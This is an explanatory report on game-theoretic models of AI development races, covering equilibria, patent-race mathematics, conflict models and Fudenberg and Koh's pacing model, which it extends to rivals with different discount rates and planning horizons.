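# Unequal discount rates between rivals in models of AI development races

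## AI race models and the role of the discount rate

An AI race model applies game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the model, two or more developers each want to be the first to build a very powerful AI system, and each can get there sooner by taking less care. Economists and AI researchers use these models to study how much danger competition adds and which rules or agreements would reduce it. In this literature, "racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means developing no faster than safety progress allows.

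Any model of a race that lasts for years needs a discount rate, which represents how much the players care about the future. Modellers almost always give every player the same rate, but real rivals are unlikely to share one. A company with expensive capital, a president with two years left in office and a ruling party that expects to govern for decades will each value a payoff ten years away differently. This difference may change how fast each of them moves and determine whether they can keep an agreement to slow down.

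Such agreements became a practical matter in 2026. More than 1,200 AI company employees backed a July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The economist Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord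 carries no penalties and does not address the speed of development. So a slowdown would for now depend on each company finding it worthwhile to hold back.

### What goes into a race model

In AI race models, companies or countries compete to be the first to finish an AI system. The winner gets all or most of a prize, such as profits, market share or political power. Each player divides its researchers and computing power between speed and safety. The less safety work goes into the finished system, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.

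In these models, a disaster usually harms everyone, including developers who took every precaution. A developer that speeds up therefore keeps the whole advantage of its speed but shares the extra risk with its rivals. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

Modellers predict what the players will do by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the example below, two developers, A and B, can each pace or race. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

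| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pacing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each of them 2, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This game is a prisoner's dilemma.

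This result depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose that a developer who races alone gets only 2, because its haste also endangers its own prize. Pacing is then the best response to pacing (3 against 2), while racing is still the best response to racing (2 against 0). The game now has two equilibria, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Much of the argument over real AI races is about which of these two payoff tables is closer to reality. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the view of people who favour racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, and then disputes it. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the winnings, that racing sacrifices safety, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too.

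### Discount rates, discount factors and planning horizons

The discount rate, written r, is the rate per year at which an actor marks down future payoffs. A payoff t years away is worth e^(-rt) times as much as the same payoff now. For games played in rounds, modellers prefer the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. If a period lasts one year, δ = e^(-r). A patient actor has a low discount rate and therefore a high discount factor.

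A third measure, the planning horizon, is easier to picture. It roughly indicates how far ahead an actor's payoffs matter to it, and it is usually set at 1/r years because an income of 1 a year forever, discounted at rate r, is worth 1/r today. An actor with a discount rate of 20 percent values a perpetual income as highly as five years of that income paid immediately.

| Discount rate r (per year) | Discount factor δ (one-year period) | Planning horizon 1/r | Value today of 100 in ten years |
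|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 20 years | 61 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 5 years | 14 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 2 years | 0.7 |

A payoff that arrives at the horizon, 1/r years from now, counts for 37 percent of its face value, so an actor with a five-year horizon still cares about year six.

A discount factor is hard to interpret without the length of its period. An actor with a discount rate of 20 percent a year has a δ of 0.82 over a year but 0.95 over a quarter, the same as a 5 percent actor has over a year. If rivals can observe and respond to each other every quarter, even a fairly impatient one has a high δ. These figures use continuous compounding, δ = e^(−rt) with t in years, but many textbooks compound once a year and write δ = 1/(1 + r). Over one year, the two formulas agree to two decimal places at 5 percent, but at 50 percent they give 0.61 and 0.67.

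Impatience is only one reason to discount the future. An official may also discount a payoff because they could lose office before it arrives. If the hazard rate, the probability per year of losing office given that it has not happened yet, is a constant h, the chance of still being in office after t years is e^(-ht). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount factor e^(-rt) gives e^(-(r+h)t), so the hazard rate adds to the discount rate r. For payoffs that depend on staying in office, an official with a pure time preference of 2 percent and a hazard rate of 18 percent behaves like someone who discounts at 20 percent, and their planning horizon (the reciprocal of the rate) falls from 50 years to 5. Behaviour in a race depends on this effective discount rate, which adds pure time preference to everything else that makes people discount the future, including the cost of capital and the chance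 of bankruptcy or death.

### Races decided in a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the earliest well-known model of an AI race, which leaves out discount rates. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s once, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when μ is small.

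A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Say that a team trims its safety by a sliver ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. Against that, it now runs an extra risk ε of ruining its own victory, and it wins one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the two are equal, which gives

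s = μ/(e × n)

or full safety if that number comes to more than 1. With two teams, maximal enmity and μ = 1, each team settles at s = 0.5, and the world faces a coin-flip chance of disaster. With five teams the risk is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, it drops to zero.

What the teams know matters too, and in an unexpected direction. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which all capabilities are public. Putting μ = 2 and maximal enmity into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

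| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody knows everything | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would benefit them. Adding teams generally increases the danger. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely comes first in a large field. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

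In the public case, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends this formula by adding a promise by every firm to give away a share of any enormous profits. If the firms pledge half, and all of them value the causes receiving the money as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves and the same lead supports twice as much safety.

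Neither discounting nor differences in discount rates play a role in this model. Suppose the outcome arrives three years after the teams choose. A team with a discount rate of 5 percent multiplies all its possible payoffs by 0.86, and a team with a rate of 50 percent multiplies them by 0.22. Each team still ranks its options in the same order, so it picks the same safety level as it would without discounting. A discount rate can change a decision only if the options have payoffs that arrive at different times.

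In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give firms a budget instead of a random capability. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows arrival. When a fixed pool of industry resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the conditional risk of doom rises. This agrees with the main result of Armstrong and colleagues, but it comes from how firms divide their resources rather than how closely matched they are.

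Their more surprising result is that there is a critical market size above which reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for a firm, rather than a positive one, and firms race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, doom costs every firm 100, and the chance of doom is 60 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 40 − 60 = −20, but a firm that stays out while others race can expect −60, because it still suffers if doom occurs. The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather do so itself. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article about the paper from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may sincerely want regulation that binds them all.

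Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional risk changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce this risk because each firm has room to spend on both speed and safety. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, classify both models as static games with once-and-for-all decisions. Firms in these models cannot watch a rival break its word and then retaliate, so something outside the model has to make the commitment credible.

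### Where patience enters

In a race that lasts over time, the discount rate matters in three places, one of which is the value of the prize. With continuous compounding, a prize of 100 that is five years away is worth 78 today to a developer with a discount rate of 5 percent, 37 at 20 percent, and only 8 at 50 percent. This suggests that patient developers will try harder, but impatient ones gain proportionally more from each year they cut from the wait. Getting the prize a year sooner raises its present value by 5 percent for a developer with a 5 percent rate and by 65 percent for one with a 50 percent rate. Which effect is larger depends on how developers gain speed, so impatient developers are not necessarily the faster ones.

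More patient developers also give more weight to a later disaster. Haste often brings benefits early, while the danger to people grows later as capabilities pull further ahead of safety work. A developer with a two-year horizon gives almost no weight to profits that a disaster would wipe out in year ten, while one with a twenty-year horizon gives them considerable weight. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater patience favours pacing for this reason.

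Discount rates also affect whether the threat of punishment can sustain an agreement. Suppose A and B play the game in the first table once a year, without end. They agree to pace, and each threatens to race forever if the other ever races, a strategy called a grim trigger. The threat is credible because once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. If both developers are patient enough, the agreement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from its strategy after any history of play. A developer that cheats gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). In today's terms, those later losses add up to 19.5 at a discount rate of 5 percent, 4.5 at 20 percent, and 1.5 at 50 percent. Developers with either of the two lower rates therefore keep the agreement, while one with a 50 percent rate cheats. This agreement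 fails between a 5 percent developer and a 50 percent one, even if the patient developer wants to keep it.

That last case hardly appears in the AI literature. The 2026 models that follow a race through time assume one common rate. Fudenberg and Koh discount both firms' profits at the same r, and Gan applies 0.25 percent a month to every lab, which is about 3 percent a year and a planning horizon of 33 years. Assuming identical players is a sensible start because it keeps the mathematics manageable and isolates the effect of competition. But when these economists report the effects of "greater patience", they are making every player more patient at once, so their results do not directly show what happens when only one side changes.

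Rivals' discount rates probably differ. Companies pay different prices for capital, and governments differ in how long their leaders can expect to stay in office. Beliefs about catastrophe also affect the rate. An actor that expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every year, whatever it does, should add 10 points to its discount rate. A rate of 5 percent then becomes 15, and a horizon of 20 years shrinks to under 7. But if the actor's own speed causes part of the danger, the same belief is a reason to slow down. Two laboratories that both put the risk at 10 percent a year could therefore draw opposite conclusions, because one thinks its rivals will cause the catastrophe regardless and the other thinks its own restraint would help.

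## How patience changes the speed of a race for a prize

An impatient developer values a distant prize less but gains more from reaching it sooner. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on whether the prize is a single sum or a lasting income, and partly on when the developer pays for its speed. Both points are easiest to see in a race with no risk of disaster.

Economists developed the basic mathematics around 1980 to study companies racing for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that each firm pays for all its research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper with the same main title, assumed instead that firms keep paying until one of them succeeds. Both papers give every firm the same discount rate. This report extends these models to two rates, using invented numbers in the calculations that follow.

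### The value of being in the race

Two firms, i and j, compete for one prize. Firm i chooses a success rate x_i, its hazard rate for making the breakthrough. A firm with a success rate of 0.5 per year and no rival would wait two years on average. Maintaining x_i costs firm i c(x_i) a year, and each further increase in the rate costs more than the last. If firm i succeeds first, it gets a prize worth W_i to it on that day, and firm j gets nothing.

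Let V_i be the value to firm i of being in the race. The firm wins at rate x_i, which turns V_i into W_i. It loses at rate x_j, which turns V_i into nothing, and it pays c(x_i) the whole time. If V_i is the right valuation, these gains and losses must add up to the annual return that the firm requires on something worth V_i, which is r_i V_i:

r_i V_i = x_i (W_i − V_i) − x_j V_i − c(x_i)

Collecting the terms in V_i gives

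V_i = (x_i W_i − c(x_i)) / (r_i + x_i + x_j)

The rival's success rate appears alongside the discount rate in the denominator. A fast rival affects firm i much as extra impatience would, since both make a prize next year worth less than a prize now.

The firm chooses the x_i that makes V_i as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero and simplifying gives a short condition, which Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, derives for the case of a common discount rate:

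c′(x_i) = W_i − V_i

The left side is the cost of a slightly higher success rate. The right side is the gain from success, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race. A firm therefore has less reason to hurry when staying in the race is worth more to it.

### When the prize is a fixed sum

If the prize is a cash award of the same size for both firms, a higher discount rate lowers V_i but does not change W_i, so the gain from success rises and the firm works harder. This holds for any cost function of the kind described above, as long as the race is worth entering.

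The cost function c(x) = x²/2 allows an exact solution. A success rate of 1 then costs 0.5 a year, and doubling the rate quadruples the cost. Writing s_i for r_i + x_j, the condition becomes x_i² + 2s_i x_i = 2W_i s_i, and firm i's best reply to its rival is

x_i = √(s_i² + 2W_i s_i) − s_i

This expression rises with s_i, so firm i speeds up if it becomes less patient, and also if its rival speeds up.

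If the patient firm has a discount rate of 5 percent, the impatient firm has a rate of 20 percent, and the prize is 1, the firms' best replies to each other are efforts of 0.69 for the patient firm and 0.71 for the impatient one. The impatient firm wins 51 percent of the time. These figures are consistent with Vickers's formula for firms with equal rates, which gives efforts of 0.68 each for two patient firms and 0.72 each for two impatient firms.

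The gap is small because the race is short. At a combined success rate of 1.40 a year, somebody wins after about eight and a half months on average, and discounting has little effect in that time. If the prize is only 0.1, both firms spend less and the race takes about six years. The patient firm then chooses a success rate of 0.078 a year and the impatient firm 0.087, so the impatient firm is 11 percent faster and wins 53 percent of the time.

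This advantage depends on the firms paying as they go. In Loury's version, each firm pays the whole cost at the start, and firm i's value is x_i W_i / (r_i + x_i + x_j) − c(x_i). Discounting then reduces the value of the prize but not the cost. A firm that becomes less patient cuts its effort whenever its own success rate, x_i, is below r_i + x_j, which is always true of two evenly matched firms. With a prize of 0.1 and an upfront cost of x²/2, the patient firm chooses a success rate of 0.157 and the impatient firm chooses 0.143, so the patient firm is faster even though the prize is a fixed sum.

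AI developers face both upfront and running costs. A company that builds its own data centre pays for most of it before the first training run, while salaries and rented computing power are running costs that stop if the company drops out. An impatient developer therefore has a reason to hurry towards a fixed prize mainly when it can rent what it needs.

### When the prize is a lasting income

The prize in Loury's model was a "constant, known, perpetual flow of rewards". An income of π a year forever is worth π/r_i on the day it starts to a firm with discount rate r_i, so the prize itself is worth more to a patient firm. With π = 0.1, winning is worth 2 to a firm with a 5 percent rate and 0.5 to a firm with a 20 percent rate.

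A higher discount rate still makes waiting more costly, but it also shrinks the prize, and the second effect always wins. Putting W_i = π/r_i into the earlier condition shows why:

x_i² + 2(r_i + x_j) x_i = 2π (1 + x_j/r_i)

If r_i goes up, the right side falls and the left side rises for any given effort, so x_i must fall to make the two equal again. In the example, the patient firm chooses an effort of 0.98 and the impatient firm 0.42, and the patient firm wins about 70 percent of the time.

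One firm's impatience also slows its rival, as a comparison with evenly matched pairs shows:

| Discount rates | Efforts | Average length of the race |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 1.35 and 1.35 | 4 months |
| 5% and 20% | 0.98 and 0.42 | 9 months |
| 20% and 20% | 0.38 and 0.38 | 16 months |

The patient firm reduces its effort from 1.35 to 0.98 when it faces an impatient rival, because it is less likely to lose the prize by taking its time. The impatient firm works slightly harder against a patient rival than against one like itself. A rise in either firm's discount rate, for instance through a higher cost of capital, would therefore slow this race somewhat. With a fixed prize and running costs, the same rise would speed up both firms a little.

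Few leads last forever. If the winner faces a constant hazard rate h of losing its lead, the income is worth π/(r_i + h), because the hazard adds to the firm's discount rate just as the hazard of losing office adds to a politician's. The next table covers leads of different lengths in the slower race. The income in each row is set so that winning is worth 0.1 to the patient firm.

| Average length of the lead | Patient firm's effort | Impatient firm's effort | Patient firm wins |
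|---|---|---|---|
| None (a fixed sum) | 0.078 | 0.087 | 47% |
| 1 year | 0.077 | 0.077 | 50% |
| 5 years | 0.074 | 0.057 | 57% |
| Forever | 0.068 | 0.024 | 74% |

The patient firm breaks even, matching its rival, when the lead lasts only about one year, although these races take between six and eleven years on average. In the faster race with a prize of 1, about five months is enough. The exact figures depend on the cost function, but the reason the break-even point comes so early is general. Impatience lowers the value of even a one-year lead by roughly an eighth in this example, and the urgency it adds is no greater than that.

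Nishihara (2021) finds a similar result in *Preemptive competition between two firms with different discount rates*, which models two firms that each choose when to invest in a new market while conditions in it fluctuate. If the patient firm has no cost disadvantage, it enters earlier and earns more. If it has one, the impatient firm may enter first, which is more likely when being first brings less of an advantage or when the market is volatile or growing slowly. Even then, the patient firm can earn more. Because the firms choose when to enter a market rather than how hard to work on an invention, the agreement between the models is encouraging but does not test the figures above.

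### When progress accumulates

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless. Vickers says they are not, strictly speaking, models of races, because past effort matters in a race. This is a serious limitation for studying AI development, because AI developers build on their earlier models, data and know-how.

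Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, model the opposite extreme, in which progress accumulates and chance has no effect. Two players start at set distances from a finishing line and take turns paying for steps towards it. They may differ in their discount rates, how much they value the prize and how efficiently they turn money into progress. Usually one player could credibly outdo any effort by the other, so the weaker player gives up and the stronger one continues as if it had no rival.

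Patience helps decide which player is stronger. Vickers shows that a more patient player will find it worthwhile to enter from further away, because a prize at the end of a long effort keeps more of its value. This is true even when the prize is a fixed sum, unlike in the memoryless race with running costs. If the prize is a flow of profits, patience also raises its value when it is won. So when two players start level and differ only in patience, the more patient one has the advantage.

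But the patient player does not necessarily run faster, because it can choose its own pace once its rival is out of the way. In the example that Vickers solves, a lone runner's spending at the finishing line is proportional to the discount rate times the value of the prize. If the prize is a fixed sum, an impatient runner therefore spends more at the finish than a patient one. If the prize is a permanent income π, the product is π whatever the discount rate, and both finish at the same speed. An impatient developer already close to the finish could therefore move faster than a patient one in the same position, although it would have been less willing to start from far back.

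### Patience as a cause of conflict

Patience can make conflict between rivals more wasteful, although people usually expect it to make them more cooperative. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, analyse a conflict that unfolds over time and show that the waste increases with the weight the contestants place on the future. It also increases with their initial resources, how fast those resources could grow and how effective conflict is.

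McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, add the option of a settlement. Two sides contest a prize every period, and each has to keep arming to protect its share. They can agree each period on how to divide the prize, but they cannot sign a binding treaty to disarm. An open fight destroys part of the current prize, but the winner keeps the whole prize in every later period and no longer has to arm.

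Patience can lead rivals to fight rather than settle, as an invented example shows. The prize is worth 100 a year, each side spends 5 a year on arms, and a fight would destroy 80 of this year's 100. If they settle, each side gets 45 a year after paying for its arms. If they fight at even odds, each side can expect only 5 this year but 50 in every later year, because the winner takes the whole prize and spends nothing more on arms. Fighting therefore leaves each side 40 worse off this year and 5 better off in every later year, on average. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those later gains are worth 98 today, so two patient sides fight. At 20 percent, they are worth only 23, so two less patient sides settle.

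McBride and Skaperdas also tested the prediction in a laboratory. Participants chose between settling for a certain payoff and gambling on a conflict. The game had a fixed probability of continuing, which represented the weight of the future. Participants chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue, and the difference was clearest when compared with a single-round game.

This doesn't contradict the result that patience can sustain an agreement to pace. A grim trigger works because a cheated player can still retaliate, whereas the loser in McBride and Skaperdas' model is gone. For AI, the effect of patience depends on how completely the first developer to succeed could shut out the others. Patience can help if rivals would soon be back in the race, because the threat of retaliation would still deter cheating. If one victory would decide the outcome for decades, patience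 makes winning more valuable. Race spending then corresponds to spending on arms in the model, and part of the attraction of winning is that the winner can spend much less afterward.

In both conflict models the two sides are equally patient, so neither model shows which side pushes harder when one is more patient than the other. The patent race with a lasting income suggests that the more patient side would push harder.

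### Which kind of prize AI leadership is

Recent economic models of AI competition treat leadership as a source of ongoing income. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each firm earns a running profit that grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the same kind of profit, and a firm that stops developing still earns from the technology it has already built. Neither model has a finish line, so a lead is valuable only while the rival stays behind.

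There are good reasons to expect a lead to last. A developer with the best AI can use it to speed up its own research, and customers whose business is built around one system may be slow to switch. A government could gain a military advantage that outlasts several changes of leadership. A lasting lead would make the more patient side more eager to race.

On the other hand, nothing like a patent protects an AI developer's lead. Rivals can hire its staff, learn from its published work and study its products. If they catch up within months, much of the prize is what the winner collects straight away, such as a large contract or a burst of publicity, which makes the prize closer to a fixed sum. But the calculations above suggest that a lead would have to be very short for this to make the impatient side faster, and even shorter if much of the spending comes up front.

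The effect of patience also depends on whether the winner can sell its lead. The founders of a start-up may have a short horizon, but if they can sell the company to patient investors after a breakthrough, their prize is the sale price, a fixed sum, even though the buyer is paying for decades of income. A government cannot sell its lead, so the lead's value to it still depends on its own patience.

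The other is whether winning would make the winner more patient. A breakthrough may remove the risk of bankruptcy or of losing office that made up much of the winner's effective discount rate. Suppose, in the earlier example with an income of 0.1 a year, that the firm with the 20 percent rate is close to bankruptcy but would discount at 5 percent once it had won. The income is then worth 2 to both firms. The struggling firm's effort rises from 0.42 to 1.38, and the patient firm's from 0.98 to 1.36. So a company short of cash, or a government that expects a breakthrough to save it at the next election, could race as hard as a far more secure rival, or slightly harder. A company whose investors would demand the same high return after a victory as before it has no such reason to hurry.

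## Slowing down under shared disaster risk when one rival is less patient

Patience matters in a further way when speed can cause a disaster that ruins every competitor, a risk absent from the patent races in the previous section. A developer that discounts the future heavily gives little weight to a danger that builds up over time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a slowdown to limit that danger. Companies would keep training models, but slowly enough to make them safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators whatever its rivals do, but Amodei expects limits on the rate of progress to require coordination among companies and eventually among governments.

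Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing shows when two competing firms would maintain a joint slowdown without enforcement. It gives both firms the same discount rate. If the rates can differ, one sufficiently impatient firm is enough to prevent a lasting joint slowdown between evenly matched rivals, however patient the other is.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each firm i has a capability A_i and chooses at every moment how fast to raise it, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. The safety threshold X is the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g < 1. A firm races when it moves at speed 1 and paces when it keeps its capability at the threshold, moving at speed g.

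The danger depends on D, which measures how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold. There is no risk while D is zero or less. Above the threshold, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ(D) that never falls as D grows, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops developing while above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up. In Gan's terms, this is a state hazard, which comes from having a dangerous model in use, rather than a step hazard, which comes from training a stronger one.

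Until disaster strikes, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_j is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, α = 2 and β = 1. One more unit of capability then multiplies a firm's own profits by 7.4 and divides its rival's by 2.7. If both firms gain a unit, the profits of each grow 2.7-fold. So progress pays even when nobody gets ahead, and getting ahead pays much more.

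The model assumes that the threshold X rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, which is a strong simplification. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the AI models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. If he is right, safety progress depends partly on capability, and also on how well developers use the time they gain by slowing down.

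### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose that both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they pace together forever, they face no danger and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). Dividing the present value of those profits by the firm's current profit rate gives the pacing value:

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If they race together forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g and may not survive. The racing value is

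R(0) = ∫ exp(−(r − α + β)t − Λ(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

where Λ(t) is the hazard accumulated up to time t, so exp(−Λ(t)) is the chance that no disaster has happened yet. The zeros in P(0) and R(0) stand for a start at zero distance from the threshold.

To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh turn the changing danger of a race into a single number. If the hazard were a constant λ, the racing value would be 1/(r − α + β + λ). They define the effective hazard as the constant that would give the true racing value:

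λeff = 1/R(0) − (r − α + β)

In the example, safety advances at half full speed (g = 1/2) and the hazard is 6.41 times D. The accumulated hazard is then 1.60t², and with r = 3 the integral R(0) is 0.345. The effective hazard is therefore 1/0.345 − 2 = 0.90. The pacing value is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, so both firms would prefer to pace.

The model does not fix the unit of time, so a discount rate of 3 need not mean an implausible 300 percent a year. If the unit is ten years, r = 3 is 30 percent a year, and the profits of two level firms grow at 10 percent a year when they race and 5 percent when they pace. The conversions to years below use this unit, although it makes AI profits grow slowly. A shorter unit would raise the annual rates of growth, danger and discounting in the same proportion.

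### Three levels of danger

Firms that both race gain (1 − g)(α − β) in growth over firms that both pace. Racing together is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is below this gain. Setting R(0) equal to P(0) gives the same condition, which determines the model's lower cutoff.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth. This is more than it would give up if the rival slowed down too, because it loses the benefit of its own progress while still facing all of the rival's. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader at the threshold prefers to pace for a while, even though the rival will use the time to catch up.

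In the example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They divide the possible outcomes into three regions, which Fudenberg and Koh describe in terms of Markov perfect equilibria. These are subgame-perfect equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current state of the race.

| Effective hazard | In general | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
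| From 0.5 to 1 | Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

With an effective hazard of 0.90, the example falls in the middle region. Both firms prefer joint pacing, but each races if it expects the other to race, as with the second set of payoffs in the opening section.

The pacing strategies also cover unequal positions, and from some starting points they lead to a race. A firm that is behind races until it catches up with a leader pacing at the threshold, and then both pace. A leader above the threshold may pause to let safety and its rival catch up, but only if safety is close enough. If the threshold is far below, the leader races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the firm would remain exposed while it waited. Even when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader above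 the threshold sometimes races a little further before pausing.

### Why patience favours pacing when danger builds up

The discount rate appears in neither cutoff and matters only through the effective hazard, a weighted average of the hazards the firms would face during the race. A moment gets more weight if its discounted profits are large and the firms are likely to survive until then. Greater patience shifts weight to later moments, which raises the average if the race becomes more dangerous over time.

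The timing of gains and losses in the example shows why. The last column below compares expected profits in a race with profits under joint pacing at the same date. The race figures account for the chance that disaster has already ended profits.

| Years of racing | Hazard per year | Chance of disaster so far | Expected profits compared with pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 3% higher |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 1% higher |
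| 5 | 16% | 33% | 14% lower |
| 10 | 32% | 80% | 67% lower |

Racing brings slightly higher expected profits for about three years and much lower ones afterwards. A firm chooses to race only if it discounts those later losses so heavily that the small early gains outweigh them.

The discount rate does not affect the choice between racing and pacing if the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold and then stays there. The expected profits of racing, relative to those of pacing, then grow or shrink at a constant rate, so the same option is ahead at every date. If racing adds 0.5 to the growth rate, every firm prefers to race when the hazard is 0.4 and to pace when it is 0.6. The effective hazard equals the fixed hazard, whatever the value of r.

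The claim that patient developers are more willing to slow down therefore depends on the danger growing as capabilities outpace safety. That is plausible for loss of control, where a more capable system can do more harm with the same flaws. It is less obviously true of a risk that arises all at once, such as the release of a model that can help someone make a particular weapon.

Recomputing the example at different discount rates, with everything else unchanged, gives these values:

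| Discount rate r | Effective hazard | Pacing value P(0) | Racing value R(0) | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.667 | 0.472 | Pacing |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.400 | Upper cutoff |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.222 | 0.216 | Both |
| 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 | Lower cutoff |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.155 | Racing |

The crossings are at r = 2.50 and r = 6.47. With a ten-year unit, the upper limit of about 6.5 means a discount rate of 65 percent a year, or a planning horizon of a year and a half. Many companies and governments are more patient than that, but the limit depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. It falls to 3.3 if the hazard rises half as steeply with D, and increases to 12.9 if the hazard rises twice as steeply. If the hazard's slope is below about 0.79, no firm would pace at any discount rate the model allows (r has to exceed α − β, which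 is 1 here).

Faster safety progress also favors pacing. It makes a race less dangerous, which alone would encourage racing, but it also lets pacing firms grow faster, so they give up less by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect outweighs the first as long as each extra unit of distance above the threshold adds no more danger than the one before. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 is just enough to make a firm with r = 7 prefer pacing.

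### What keeps a pacing firm from breaking away

A firm that prefers joint pacing to joint racing might still prefer to speed up while its rival keeps pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that it cannot do this when capabilities are visible. Both firms can pace under the threat of a grim trigger, meaning that if either speeds up, the other races from then on. Because the rival responds at once and no firm can exceed full speed, a firm that speeds up never builds a lead and gets only the value of the joint race, R(0).

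Permanent joint pacing from a tie at the threshold is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if, for each firm and at every later point on the path, pacing is worth at least as much as racing. This condition is less demanding than the one for the yearly prisoner's dilemma in the opening section, where a firm that cheated collected a full year of extra profit before its rival could react. If firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, reactions are delayed in this model too, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

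The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, which can differ between the two firms. It requires a ceiling on the hazard, no higher than the upper cutoff (1 − g)α, to make the threat of racing credible. Being one unit of capability further back lowers the logarithm of a firm's profits by α. With the ceiling in place, it reduces accumulated hazard by at most α, so neither firm gains by slowing down once its rival has started to race.

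Only the "if" part depends on the ceiling. A firm tied with its rival can always race and get at least R(0), whatever the rival does. It gets exactly R(0) if the rival races too. If the rival holds back, the firm earns higher profits because it pulls ahead, and the danger is the same because the racing firm sets the frontier. No equilibrium can give a firm less than it can guarantee itself, so a firm with R(0) above P(0) will not pace forever.

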